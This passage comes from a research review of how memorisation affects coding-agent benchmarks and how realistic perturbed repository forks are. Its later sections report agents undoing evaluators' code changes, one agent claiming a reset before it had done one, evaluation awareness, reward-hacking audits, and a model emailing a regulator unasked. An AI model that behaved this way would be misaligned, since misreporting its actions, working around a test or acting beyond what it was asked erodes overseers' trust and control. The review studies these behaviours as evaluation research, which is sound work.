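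Chen and colleagues could make a better comparison by splitting the falls by the recall grades they already have from their expert questioning. This would compare tasks from the same projects, with the same kind of new names, that differ mainly in what the model remembers. They used the grades only to pick Gemini's 300 tasks and did not run Gemini on the other 200.

When Mahmud and colleagues made small rewrites to individual statements, scores fell by an average of about 1.6 points on SWE-bench Verified and 2.8 on SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's audit found memorisation to be rarer on Pro, so if lost memory were the main cause, the falls should have been larger on Verified. This points towards added difficulty for small rewrites, but the evidence is weak because a few odd tasks have a large influence on the Pro average.

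### Old and new bugs in Java

De Koning and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to connect such falls with memory. They asked models to repair single Java functions without tools. Each model received the whole faulty function, its documentation, one failing test and that test's error trace. It answered ten separate prompts about the original function and ten about an altered version. The alterations replaced some names with synonyms and applied the six kinds of control-flow and operator rewrite that Drăgoi later borrowed. A prompt counted as a success if at least one suggested patch passed the project's tests. The three commercial models suggested five patches per prompt, and the four open models suggested one.

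The main benchmark was Defects4J, a long-established collection of 854 bugs from mature Java projects. Every model did worse on the altered code:

| Model | Bugs counted | Original | Altered | Fall in points | Share of original score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 409 | 77.3% | 72.4% | 4.9 | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 349 | 65.9% | 61.9% | 4.0 | 6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 279 | 57.2% | 51.4% | 5.8 | 10% |
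| Gemma 2 27B | 201 | 44.4% | 36.1% | 8.3 | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 179 | 35.1% | 19.1% | 16.0 | 46% |
| Mistral 7B | 110 | 25.6% | 18.7% | 6.9 | 27% |
| StarCoder2 7B | 36 | 13.9% | 6.1% | 7.8 | 56% |

(The paper's abstract gives the falls as percentages, but they are percentage points.)

Some individual results are too extreme to be chance. Claude fixed one bug in jsoup, a library for reading web pages, with all ten prompts on the original code and with none on the altered code. But this result doesn't show whether the changes prevented recall or confused the model.

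For comparison, De Koning and colleagues used GitBug-Java, a collection of bugs that developers fixed between January and October 2023. They report results for the three commercial models:

| Model | Bugs counted | Original | Altered | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37 | 68.1% | 68.4% | +0.3 |
| GPT-4o | 17 | 50.6% | 52.4% | +1.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15 | 55.3% | 46.7% | −8.7 |

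None of these changes is statistically significant. Subtracting the falls on the newer bugs from those on Defects4J gives an estimated memory effect of 5.2 points for Claude, 5.8 for GPT-4o and −2.9 for GPT-4o-mini. Two of the three results fit the memory explanation, but all three are very uncertain because there are so few newer bugs.

The models could also have seen any of the fixes for the newer bugs, since the paper reports that training data run to October 2023 for the two GPT models and to about November 2023 for Claude. The comparison is between bugs that had been public for years and bugs that had been public for months. If the models did remember some of the newer fixes, the subtraction would understate memory's contribution.

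### How choosing solved bugs creates a fall

The "bugs counted" columns point to a flaw in the design. De Koning and colleagues counted a bug only if the model had fixed it at least once in ten prompts on the original code, and then used those same ten prompts to calculate the original score. The score would therefore fall even if the changes had no effect.

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of fixing each of a large group of bugs on any prompt, whether or not the code has been altered. Over ten prompts, the chance of at least one success is

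1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 40%

The filter therefore keeps the 40% of bugs on which the model got lucky. Their average original score is 0.05 / 0.40, or about 12.5%. The filter doesn't apply to results on the altered code, so the average there is the true 5%. Because of this *regression to the mean*, the score appears to fall by 7.5 points even though the model's ability hasn't changed.

The size of the false fall depends on how often the model can really fix the bug:

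| True success rate | Share of bugs kept | Original score among those kept | Score on retest | False fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 10.5% | 1% | 9.5 |
| 5% | 40% | 12.5% | 5% | 7.5 |
| 10% | 65% | 15.4% | 10% | 5.4 |
| 20% | 89% | 22.4% | 20% | 2.4 |
| 50% | 99.9% | 50.0% | 50% | 0.0 |

With ten prompts, the false fall can't exceed 10 points, so it can't fully explain Llama's fall of 16.0 points. It also can't explain much of Claude's fall of 4.9 points. Even if Claude's true success rate were 5% on a fifth of its counted bugs, the filter would add only about 1.5 points.

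The filter, however, could explain most of StarCoder2's 7.8-point fall. If StarCoder2's true success rate were 7.6% on every bug it could fix at all, the filter would raise its original score to 13.9%, exactly the reported figure. The scores would also vary from bug to bug by about as much as they did. A retest on the unchanged code would then give 7.6%, compared with the 6.1% it scored on the altered code. Under these simple assumptions, the filter accounts for more than 6 of the 7.8 points.

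A similar problem affects the breakdown by difficulty. De Koning and colleagues call a bug easy if the model fixed it in at least 70% of the original prompts, and report that easy bugs suffered most. But a bug with a true success rate of 60% will score 70% or more by chance about 38% of the time. Such bugs average 76% on the original and would return to 60% on a retest. The medium bugs are better evidence because chance moves their scores in both directions. Every model's median fall on those bugs was about 10 points.

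The remedy is to choose the bugs with one set of prompts and measure the original score with a fresh set. Drăgoi also selected tasks that agents could sometimes solve, but found no measurable fall. If the same runs selected the tasks and supplied the original scores, the selection would have biased the results towards a fall, so it can't explain why there wasn't one.

### Do models lose more on code they find familiar?

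De Koning and colleagues also tested whether the falls were larger on code that a model seemed to know. Their measure was *negative log-likelihood* (NLL), which is low when a model finds a text predictable. For a single token *x*<sub>i</sub>,

NLL(*x*<sub>i</sub>) = −log *p*(*x*<sub>i</sub> | all earlier tokens)

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to that token. A token that the model gave a 90% chance scores about 0.1, while one it gave a 1% chance scores about 4.6. Averaging over a file gives one number for the whole file. (Perplexity, used in the CodeCleaner study, is the exponential of this average.) De Koning and colleagues calculated it for the original file containing each bug. They could do this only for the four open models, because the companies behind the other three don't reveal the necessary probabilities.

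They then ranked the bugs by NLL and compared the ranking with the change in success. A positive correlation means that success fell more on files with a lower NLL, which the model found more familiar:

| Model | Rank correlation | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2 7B | 0.40 | 0.080 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.30 | 0.001 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.22 | 0.049 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 | 0.047 |

These correlations are modest, although the abstract calls them strong. Squaring them suggests that familiarity accounts for roughly 9% of the variation for Gemma and 3% for Llama. Two of the *p*-values are just below the usual limit of 0.05, and with four models tested, one such result could easily be chance. Only Gemma's *p*-value would pass a stricter limit that allows for the four tests.

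The calculation also covers only the more familiar half of the bugs. When De Koning and colleagues divided all the bugs into five groups by NLL, the most familiar group had the largest average fall for every model. But for Gemma, Mistral and StarCoder2, the fall grew again in the least familiar group. De Koning and colleagues suggest that models have low confidence on unfamiliar code, so any change can disrupt their predictions. If so, perturbation can lower scores without removing any memory, and a fall alone can't show whether memory was removed.

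Low NLL doesn't prove memory either, because code can be predictable when it is repetitive or follows common conventions. A model may depend on those conventions without having seen the file. De Koning and colleagues correctly argue that their changes can't distort the measure, since they calculated it on the original code. But rewriting may still reduce a model's performance more on conventional code, even if the model hasn't memorized it.

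The pattern across projects fits lost memory a little better than added difficulty. For Gemma, several of the projects with low NLL and large falls come from the oldest version of Defects4J, which has had the longest to spread into training data. Lang and Math, two libraries of general-purpose functions, are the clearest examples.

Moving an `else if` inside a plain `else` did the most damage for Claude and GPT-4o. This change disturbs remembered text but also adds a level of nesting, so it does little to show whether the fall reflects lost memory or added difficulty. Renaming alone had a clear effect only on Gemma.

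### Do new names hide the project or its meaning?

Renaming a class from `QuerySet` to `LedgerSuite` hides a name the model can recall from Django, but it also replaces a helpful name with a misleading one. SchrodingerRepo's largest falls come from misleading names like this, so they could be due to the loss of meaningful names as much as to reduced recall.

Synonyms should help separate lost memory from added difficulty, since they change a name but keep most of its meaning. In the Java projects that Drăgoi renamed with synonyms, neither agent's score fell measurably. Remembering the exact names may help an agent little, and SchrodingerRepo's names may have done harm because they were misleading. Alternatively, the agents may have recognised the code despite the synonyms and kept using what they remembered. The recognition test described earlier would help decide between these explanations.

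The two studies also differ in ways that have nothing to do with the choice of words:

- **Fame:** Drăgoi's tasks come from Google's storage client and Yasson, which are probably much less prominent in training data than Django. Agents may have had little memory to lose.
- **Language:** Java's declared types still tell the reader what a renamed variable holds, whereas Python code often relies on the name alone.
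- **Scaffold:** Drăgoi's agents had more tools and worked without a translator.

Drăgoi credits the feedback that agents get from running code, and cites an experiment by Orvalho and Kwiatkowska as support. The models had to predict a short program's output without running it, whereas an agent could have run the program and read the answer. After changes that preserved the programs' behaviour, accuracy fell by up to 70% for Gemini 3 and 68% for GPT-5.2.

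Feedback can't be the whole explanation, though, because mini-SWE-agent can also read files and run tests, and its scores fell. Feedback also makes the results harder to interpret, because an agent can use it to recover from both lost memory and added difficulty. If an agent's score doesn't fall, it may not have relied on memory, or it may have made up for the loss with extra work.

### Old names as a sign of recall

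The names an agent writes can be more direct evidence of memory than its score. An agent confused by new names is unlikely to write the original ones unless it remembers them.

Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, counted how often models wrote the old names. Their task was to update two small web applications from version 1 to version 2 of Pydantic, a popular Python library for checking data. They renamed parts of the library, so that `pydantic` became `valirex` and `BaseModel` became `RexBase`, and recorded which name the model used for each renamed item:

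- **Correct:** only the new name appears.
- **Stale:** only the original name appears.
- **Mixed:** both names appear.
- **Invented:** the model uses some other name.

They renamed 5, 10 or 19 items in a total of 52 trials, choosing either the most central items or a random selection:

| Items renamed | Correct | Mixed | Stale or invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30% | 8% | 62% |
| 10 | 18% | 35% | 47% |
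| 19 | 18% | 39% | 43% |

The last column is not reported directly, but it follows from the other two if the four categories cover every item. Invented names appeared only when more than five items had new names, so the 62% in the first row must all be stale names. The models mostly used the names they had memorized when there were a few changes, but often used old and new names in the same file when there were more.

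This suggests a third reason for a fall in scores, besides lost memory and harder code. The model may still remember the original, and that memory may now mislead it. An agent that had never seen Pydantic would have no reason to write `BaseModel` and might do better on the renamed version. The subtraction at the start of this section counts this harm as part of memory's effect, although the harm doesn't measure how much memory helped on the original.

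Classifying and counting the names in the model's output works even when the program doesn't run, and it doesn't require a second set of unfamiliar projects. But the count covers only one library and the unusual task of updating code to a new version, which may prompt the model to use old names more than fixing a bug does. The count also shows that recall occurred, but not how much of the fall in scores it caused.

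In a related experiment, Mohammadi and colleagues gave models from seven families only a description of the Pydantic task, with no code or tools. With the real library names, 32 of 36 trials passed the same 53 of the 79 tests. With every name replaced, 66 of 70 trials passed the same 24. The models weren't reading the repository, so the gap can't come from the code becoming harder to read. It shows how much the models could do from memory when the names matched, but not how much an agent would lose if it could read the renamed code. The researchers also ran a few trials with tools, on a version with irrelevant code added to the files, but too few to show an effect. Claude Code succeeded in one of six trials with the real names and none of three with new ones, and Codex succeeded in two of six and two of three.

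### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Comparing famous projects with obscure ones will always leave some doubt, because they differ in more than fame. A better experiment would control what the model has seen:

1. Collect about 20 private projects that no public model has trained on, and split them at random into groups A and B.
2. Make two copies of an open model. Continue training one on the code, history and issues of group A, and the other on those of group B. Leave out the fixes for the tasks in the test.
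3. Check that the training worked, for example by asking each copy to name the right file from an issue alone.
4. Have both copies attempt the tasks in both groups, on the originals and on the same variants, with the same scaffold.

Every task is then familiar to one copy and unfamiliar to the other. Both copies work with the same quality of names, the same language and tools, and the same translator faults, if any. If the score of the copy that saw the project falls further than the other's, the extra fall comes from memory of the project. If that copy scores lower on the variant than the copy that never saw the project, its memory is misleading it. Repeating the training with the fixes included would measure how much remembering them adds.

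Three kinds of variant would separate lost memory from lost meaning. One uses misleading names but adds a glossary that explains each name in plain words, without giving the original. The entry for `LedgerSuite` might be "a list of database records, fetched when needed".

| Variant | If memory is the cause | If meaning is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | The familiar copy falls further, unless it recognises the project | Neither copy falls much |
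| Misleading names | The familiar copy falls further | Both copies fall by about the same amount |
| Misleading names with a glossary | The familiar copy still falls further | Both copies recover most of the loss |

Models can use such explanations well, at least for simple tasks. When Mohammadi and colleagues asked models to update code for four invented libraries, none of 154 trials succeeded without the rules. With the rules and source files in the prompt, 299 of 300 trials met at least 9 of the 12 requirements. A glossary could restore the score on the familiar copy partly by helping the model recognise the project, so the researchers should count original names in every condition.

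An 80% chance of detecting an extra fall of 5 points would require roughly 8,000 runs for each kind of variant, assuming the same noise as in the earlier worked example. This could be, for example, 200 tasks, each run ten times in each of the four combinations of copy and repository. Mahmud and colleagues did more than twice as many runs for their study, so this is feasible.

The main weakness of this experiment is that briefly training a model on a few extra projects may produce a different kind of memory from seeing Django thousands of times in the original training data. Commercial models can be tested this way only if their makers run the experiment. Otherwise, the best available comparison is between famous projects and projects first published after the training cutoff, matched for language, size and original score, with the same three kinds of variant.

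## What realism does each transformation give up?

A misleading name can lower an agent's score by making code hard to read, and it can also make the repository look fake. Fake-looking code makes the score in a study of coding skill a worse guide to how well the agent does ordinary work. In a study of conduct, it may stop the agent from treating the code as somebody's real project.

### What developers consider natural

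Le-Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) interviewed four senior developers for *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Neural Program Repair with Natural Robustness Testing*, and three were unsure what it means for a code change to be natural. The researchers used the interviews to write concrete criteria, which ten developers then applied to more than 1,000 pairs of original and rewritten programs (1,178 in the abstract, 1,098 in the introduction). The researchers created the pairs by applying 18 semantics-preserving transformations to bugs in Defects4J.

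The developers judged 58.8% of the rewrites natural and 19.3% unnatural. Changes to whole statements did worst, with 62.4% judged unnatural. Renaming could also produce unnatural code, such as when a tool changed the parameter `val1` to `b5saeqw1`.

Le-Cong and colleagues also tested neural repair tools, which are older systems trained specifically to fix bugs. Natural rewrites made up 58.8% of all rewrites and 52.4% of those that changed a tool's result. If the tools were tested on the same mix, the other rewrites were about 30% more likely than natural ones to change a result. Natural rewrites alone still changed the results for between 8.8% and 29.4% of the bugs, sometimes for the better. Unnatural code therefore exaggerates a tool's fragility but doesn't account for all of it.

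De Koning and colleagues chose CodeCocoon's transformations from this set, keeping only those that the developers had rated highly and that suit ordinary Java. But the developers rated individual rewrites, while Drăgoi applied the control-flow rewrites to every Java source file. A large project with hardly any `for` loops looks like the output of a program, even though a single `while` loop where most people would write `for` looks like a personal habit. Chen and colleagues had people check that their variants posed the same task, but not that the code looked natural.

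Le-Cong and colleagues propose an automatic measure of naturalness that compares how predictable code is to a language model before and after a rewrite. Given one natural and one unnatural rewrite, it would rank them correctly about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the studies of memorisation described earlier treat predictability as a sign that a model has memorised the code. A drop in predictability could therefore mean that the code is less familiar to the model or that it is less natural. Someone who wants to remove familiarity but keep naturalness can't rely on either kind of measure, and has to read the code.

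### Names that don't fit

Synonyms usually look normal on their own. The trouble starts when they disagree with the text around them, as in this invented version of `get_page`:

```python
def fetch_sheet(entries, index, sheet_size=20):
    # Other sites link to old pages, so never renumber them.
    if index < 1:
        raise BadSheet("Page number too low")
```

The code is about sheets, but the comment and the error message are about pages. Real comments go out of date, so a developer might ignore one mismatch. Hundreds of mismatches between the same two words suggest that a program renamed the code but not the text. Replacing "page" in the text too would produce phrases such as "front sheet" and "home sheet".

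The quality of the synonyms also depends on how the tool finds them. CodeCocoon shows a language model the surrounding code, so the suggestions usually fit. Mahmud and colleagues look up local variables in WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. This lookup can pick the wrong sense of a word, such as treating `page` as a boy who runs errands. If no synonym is suitable, their tool generates five random letters. A name like `qzkte` is much more conspicuous than a clumsy synonym, although renaming a local variable affects only one function.

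Unrelated words create a different problem. In SchrodingerRepo's version of Django, the class name `LedgerSuite` and the path `storage_engine/object_models/anchor.py` are each believable, but together they don't describe any line of business. A real billing system has invoices, customers and tax rates, and the same terms appear in its tests and documentation. A developer reading this version would find no such consistent set of terms and would wonder what the project was for.

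Choosing all the new words from one field, such as payroll, would make them more consistent, but a disguised Django would still behave like a web framework, so an agent would have good reason to doubt that it's a payroll program. It's easier to present it as a company's in-house web framework, which the agent has little reason to doubt.

### Shuffled methods and rewritten statements

Reordering probably gives up the least realism. Python developers usually put `__init__`, which sets up a new object, at the top of a class, and keep pairs such as `open` and `close` together. A shuffled class doesn't follow these conventions, and a heading such as "Helper functions" may end up above other code. But many real files are untidy, so a reader would probably blame the disorder on neglect.

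Control-flow rewrites range from ordinary to strange. Some developers write `1 > number`, and many would put an error case before the normal one. Few would write a loop that calls `next` by hand and catches `StopIteration`. Splitting `if A and B` into two nested `if` statements looks normal unless there is an `else` block, which the tool has to copy to both levels.

The rewrites that Mahmud and colleagues use can also pile up in one function. This invented example has an always-true condition, a redundant error handler and a double negation:

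```python
def export(posts, path):
    if not (2 > 3) or (False and 1 == 1):
        try:
            rows = []
            for post in posts:
                if not not (post.published):
                    rows.append(post.title)
            save(path, rows)
        except Exception:
            raise
```

A developer might forgive any one of these, but all three in one short function look deliberate.

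Real projects also contain dead code, but it is usually a working function that somebody stopped using and forgot to delete. The planted methods contain only a block under `if False`, and the same method name, taken from the issue, can appear in many unrelated classes. Old functions copied from elsewhere in the project would look more natural, but they might reveal the original or help the agent with its task.

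### What agents do when they notice

There is direct evidence that agents notice such changes. In some runs by Mahmud and colleagues, agents described the code as "obfuscated". They then reacted in different ways:

| Model and project | Reaction |
|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5, qutebrowser | Found the commit that added the changes and undid them |
| Claude Opus 4.5, qutebrowser | Worked out that the complicated conditions were always true, and simplified them in its patch |
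| MiniMax M2.5, qutebrowser | Avoided the altered core files and looked for information elsewhere |
| Qwen3.6-27B, Matplotlib | Decided to reset the repository, and said several times that it had done so before it actually did |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Requests | Read altered code repeatedly and never mentioned it |

An agent that restores the repository is working on the original again, but its result still counts towards the variant's score, so the measured effect of the perturbation is too small. An agent that tidies the code produces a longer patch, which creates more chances to break something. Avoiding the altered files takes extra time.

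Mahmud and colleagues limited the decoys because resets were frequent and, in their view, a reset destroys the measurement instead of making the task harder. The limits on keywords and files were the only settings they chose from observation.

They don't report how often agents noticed. Their detailed analysis covers 20 runs, chosen by hand for unusual results or because a language model had flagged them as likely cases of interference. These runs show what can happen, but not how common it is. It is also hard to tell what happened when an agent doesn't mention the changes. In the Requests run, Opus may have missed them or noticed them without commenting.

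Some kinds of change are probably easier to detect than others. Mahmud and colleagues say double negation is easier to miss, but in the Requests run the agent didn't mention even the always-true conditions. Their variants also keep the projects' real names, so an agent could recognise qutebrowser and notice that the code differs from what it remembers. Renaming the project might make it harder to recognise, but would add the mismatched vocabulary described above.

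Evaluators could get a rough detection rate for any set of variants by searching the logs for words such as "obfuscated", "auto-generated" and "tampered" in the agent's reasoning, and for commands that restore files. They could then check what share of the altered lines survived in the final repository. They should also search the logs of runs on the unmodified original, because agents complain about ordinary code too and sometimes restore files to undo their own mistakes.

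### Moved files and a missing past

A moved file looks normal if every reference to it changes to match. In the `get_page` example, `listing/slices.py` is as believable as `pagination.py`. The import chains and fake copies that Li and colleagues added are harder to explain, because they make a project look as if somebody had abandoned a reorganisation halfway. That can happen in a real company, but a developer would expect to find it in only a few places, with a comment or commit explaining it.

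Replacing the git history makes hundreds of thousands of lines of mature code appear to have arrived in one commit. Companies sometimes import projects this way when they change version-control systems, so a scenario could include such a migration. The rest of the repository would then have to be consistent with the migration. For example, a comment that cites a ticket number to explain a workaround implies that a ticket system exists, and an agent may ask to see it.

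Popular open-source software has releases, users' questions and other packages that depend on it. A renamed copy has none of these, and an agent with web access could quickly find that out. Their absence is odd only if the project claims to be public, so the copy can be presented as internal software, provided the documentation doesn't invite strangers to contribute.

### Changed behaviour

A semantic mutation can look completely natural if the code, tests and documentation are consistent. A reader can't tell from `newest_first=False` that the public project uses `True`. Realism also depends on which convention is changed. A framework that counts pages from 0 internally is believable, but one whose page links start at 0 would annoy its users, and a developer would wonder why nobody had fixed it.

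A model that recalls the original may mistake even a coherent change for a bug. It could change the new default back, just as it might remove a redundant guard. Renaming the project as well should make this less likely, because the model would have less reason to expect the public project's behaviour.

### When an agent suspects a test

In a conduct study, the worry is *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that would use a stolen password in real work might not use it if it inferred that researchers were watching. Another might misbehave because it inferred that nothing was at stake. Either result would be a poor guide to the model's conduct outside the test.

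A search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that measures evaluation awareness in perturbed repositories, although one may exist. The closest evidence comes from simulated audits, in which one model plays the user and writes the tool outputs while a target model works on the task.

Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, studied audits for reward hacking, which means gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task. They showed the target model pairs of transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and measured how often it ranked the audit as more realistic (the *realism win rate*). A rate of 50% would mean that the model can't tell them apart. Giving the auditor real system prompts (a model's standing instructions), tool definitions and codebases raised the average from 4.6% to 32.8%. This supports using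 real code but doesn't show how much the codebases contributed on their own.

Running models in more realistic software doesn't always help much. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) ran target models inside programs that developers normally use, such as Claude Code. The win rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 9% to 21%, but the other four targets still reached only 2% or 3%. Using these programs did not make the models less likely to say that they suspected a test.

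Many of those audits involved dramatic situations, such as a chance for the model to copy itself elsewhere, which could have given them away whatever the code looked like. So Ahlqvist and colleagues also started audits with the first message from each of 50 real coding sessions, and compared each result with the original session. Even with the same task, the best single technique still had a win rate below 20% for Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8.

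A forked repository may be more realistic than these simulations in one respect, because its files exist and its test results come from running the tests, so no model has to invent them consistently. But the fork may add its own clues, such as odd names and a missing history, which neither study tested.

It is also unclear how much realism changes models' behaviour. Kissane and colleagues found no significant change in the rate of reward hacking, despite the large rise in realism. Ahlqvist and colleagues had the target model criticise the auditor's messages and simulated results before the auditor used them. Scores for concerning behaviour then rose for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and fell for GPT-5.5.

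The content of the audits changed too, which makes those results hard to interpret. GPT-5.5's high score in the ordinary audits came largely from drastic steps nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator after finding evidence of wrongdoing. The more realistic audits no longer created the situations that provoked those steps, so the model may have behaved differently for that reason rather than because it was less suspicious.

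An agent that notices altered code may suspect a faulty formatting tool, a hostile contributor or a company trying to protect its code, rather than a test. These suspicions can affect the results of a conduct study. Suppose the scenario tests whether an agent uses a password it finds. If the agent believes an intruder has tampered with the repository, it may report the password for that reason and appear more cautious than it normally is.

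Remarks in an agent's reasoning therefore need careful reading. Ahlqvist and colleagues treat unprompted remarks as a lower bound on evaluation awareness, because a model can suspect a test without saying so. Asking the model to pick out the test probably gives something closer to an upper bound, since it then knows what to look for.

Researchers could apply the same method to perturbed repositories by running one harmless task on a private project and on several disguised forks, then asking the model which sessions came from real work. If it identified the forks with misleading names as artificial but not those with synonyms, the misleading names would be the likely cause. Running the conduct scenario on both kinds of fork would then show whether the model's suspicion affected its behaviour.

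### When knowing the project is part of the job

Perturbation can also make a test less realistic by removing knowledge that agents have in ordinary use. A developer who asks an agent to fix Django has no reason to hide its names. In the Django case from Chen and colleagues, the 37 actions taken on the original are a better guide to that developer's costs than the 217 taken on the disguised copy.

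This is a good objection for work on well-known public code, where an agent's memory of the project will help with new bugs as well as old ones. Only its memory of specific fixes won't carry over, because new bugs have no published fixes. A perturbation that removes both kinds of memory will probably underestimate how well the agent does on such projects.

The objection is much weaker for private code, because a model can't remember interfaces it has never seen. *CoCA* (2026), a thesis on extending GitHub Copilot for the chip-equipment maker ASML, gives internal APIs (the interfaces between a company's own programs) as one reason industrial code remains difficult for language models. Private projects also use public libraries, and SchrodingerRepo keeps this part realistic by leaving the names of outside libraries unchanged.

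A disguised public project may still be harder than a private one, because SchrodingerRepo's names often mislead, while employees usually choose names that suit their company's work. On a private project of similar difficulty, an agent would have sensible names but no memory of the code, so its score should fall between its scores on the original and the disguised variant. This estimate is rough, because private code may have worse documentation than Django, and the model may still recall some of the original despite the disguise.

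### What each change costs

The realism column below is a judgement from the evidence above, because no study has rated all these changes on one scale. The last column is based on how the existing tools work.

| Change | What it removes | What it costs in realism | What it costs to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym renaming | Exact names | Low to moderate: code and comments may use different words | High for a whole project: suggestions for each name, matching tests and some repairs by hand |
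| Unrelated renaming | Exact names and most of their meaning | Moderate to high: the vocabulary fits no real subject | High: a consistent mapping, plus a translator or changes to every file |
| Reordering | The familiar sequence of functions and methods | Low: the file looks untidy | Low in Java, moderate in Python, where some definitions must come first |
| Control-flow rewrites | The exact wording of statements | Low for swapped branches, high for hand-written iterators and double negations | Moderate: each rewrite needs rules about where it is safe |
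| Dead code and decoys | Little memory, but searches become less useful | High when the same pattern appears in many places | Moderate: the code must not affect programs that inspect themselves |
| File moves | Remembered paths | Low for a simple move, high for long import chains and fake copies | Moderate to high: imports, settings and tests must change too |
| Changed behaviour | The remembered fix, if it relies on the old behaviour | Low if the project is consistent and the convention is sensible | Very high: somebody has to check the code, tests and documentation together |
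| New git history | Old names and later fixes | Moderate: a mature project appears to have no past | Low |

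## When is a perturbed fork a better choice than new, private or generated code?

A team can avoid the costs of disguising a project by testing agents on code that the model hasn't seen. It can collect tasks that developers created after the model's training, buy private code, or have a model write a codebase from scratch. These are rough judgements of how the four sources compare:

| | Perturbed fork | Post-cutoff tasks | Private code | Code written by a model |
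|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | The model may see through the disguise | The fix is new, but the project may be familiar | Lowest, while the code stays private | No copy to recall, but common designs |
| Realism | Real code with odd names or no history | High | Highest | Often too small and tidy |
| Cost | Moderate, if checked tasks already exist | Low per task once a pipeline works | High | Low for a small project, high for a large one |
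| Breadth | Limited to the original tasks | Many projects, few tasks a month | Few companies | Any subject or language |
| Lifespan | Long, with fresh variants | Until models train on the tasks | Long, unless the code leaks | Until somebody publishes it |

### New tasks from public projects

*SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) covers many repositories because it automates task collection. The team started with about 450,000 pull requests and used a language model to work out how to install each project. This produced 21,336 working tasks from 3,468 repositories, and the team chose 294 tasks from 169 repositories for ranking models. SWE-bench Verified is much narrower. According to Brand and Denain, five projects supply over 80% of its tasks, and half of its issues date from 2020 or earlier.

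Badertdinov and colleagues compared seven open models on SWE-bench Verified and on new tasks from March and April 2025:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 39.7% | 21.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 35.2% | 21.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.1% | 11.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 16.0% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 11.3% | 9.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.8% | 5.3% |
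| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 4.9% | 3.2% |

All seven models did worse on the new tasks, as would be expected if they had memorized the old ones. But people had screened the old tasks for clear descriptions and fair tests, while a language model assessed the new ones. That language model agreed with human reviewers 67% of the time on whether a task's tests were correct, compared with 56% for always giving the more common answer. Badertdinov and colleagues acknowledge that some of the new tasks may therefore be impossible to solve from the issue alone.

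SWE-bench Live, another collection of recent tasks, shows an even larger gap. Zhang, He and colleagues (*SWE-bench Goes Live!*, 2025) collected 1,319 issues from January 2024 to April 2025 and tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the OpenHands scaffold. The model resolved 43.2% of SWE-bench Verified and 19.25% of the newer tasks under the same settings.

The agent's familiarity with the projects explains little of that gap. It resolved only 23% of the 216 newer tasks from SWE-bench's own projects, compared with 19% of the rest, a difference that could easily be chance.

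The newer tasks are also much bigger. Their reference fixes change 103 lines on average, while Brand and Denain report averages of 5 to 14 lines for about nine in ten SWE-bench Verified tasks. On SWE-bench Live, the agent solved 48% of tasks with a one-file fix of under five lines, but fewer than 10% of those with a fix spanning three or more files. Its score also changed little between issues from early 2024 and early 2025, although the older issues had more time to enter training data. So task size may explain more of the gap than memory does.

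A perturbed fork avoids this problem because the bug and the deciding tests stay the same. Chen and colleagues prefer it for a different reason. They argue that live benchmarks have too few tasks and too narrow a range of issues. They are right about the number of tasks. The March 2026 edition of SWE-rebench, which they used for their post-cutoff control, has 110 tasks, so a score of 50% is uncertain by about 9 points either way. Their criticism of breadth is less convincing, since SWE-rebench covers many more projects than the benchmark they perturbed.

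### Private code

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) took the public tasks in *SWE-Bench Pro* from 11 projects with copyleft licences such as the GPL, because they expected companies to avoid training on such code. They kept 858 tasks from 12 similar projects unpublished, to check later whether developers had tuned their models to the public tasks. They also bought code from startups and made 276 tasks from 18 of those private codebases.

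Their paper reports that Claude Sonnet 4 resolved 42.7% of the public tasks and 9.1% of the commercial ones. This probably exaggerates the difference between public and private code. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, the benchmark's public leaderboard, gives the same 42.7% for a run with up to 250 turns and no spending limit. The commercial scores seem to come from earlier runs, which had a limit of 50 turns and capped spending. Scale's own comparison of public and private code gives much smaller gaps:

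| Model | Public | Commercial | Gap in points | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 | −1 to 10 |
| GPT-5 | 23.1% | 14.9% | 8.2 | 3 to 13 |

The private tasks may be harder, so these gaps don't measure contamination either. Whatever their cause, the gaps still matter to a company that wants to know how well an agent will do on the company's own code.

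The best scores now depend heavily on which version of the benchmark is used:

| Task set | Tasks | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, original version | 731 | 61.5% | Muse Spark 1.1 |
| Commercial | 276 | 51.5% | Muse Spark 1.1 |
| Unpublished | 858 | Scale does not publish scores | |
| Public, revised version | 642 | 99.4% | Claude Opus 5 |

The first score comes from Scale's leaderboard, and the second comes second-hand from Morph, a software vendor. Morph also notes that several of the newest models, including Claude Opus 5, are on neither of Scale's leaderboards. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) made the revised version by repairing or removing many faulty tasks, as described in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. The jump from 61.5% to 99.4% reflects both better models and better tasks.

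Scaffolds affect the scores too. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that GPT-5.4 scored 50.5% with a plain command line and 54.7% with Codex. OpenAI had reported 57.7%.

Outsiders can't check tasks built from private code because the code is secret. The large audits of SWE-bench Pro, for example, covered only the public set. Deng and colleagues used much the same process to build the commercial set, so it may well have similar faults.

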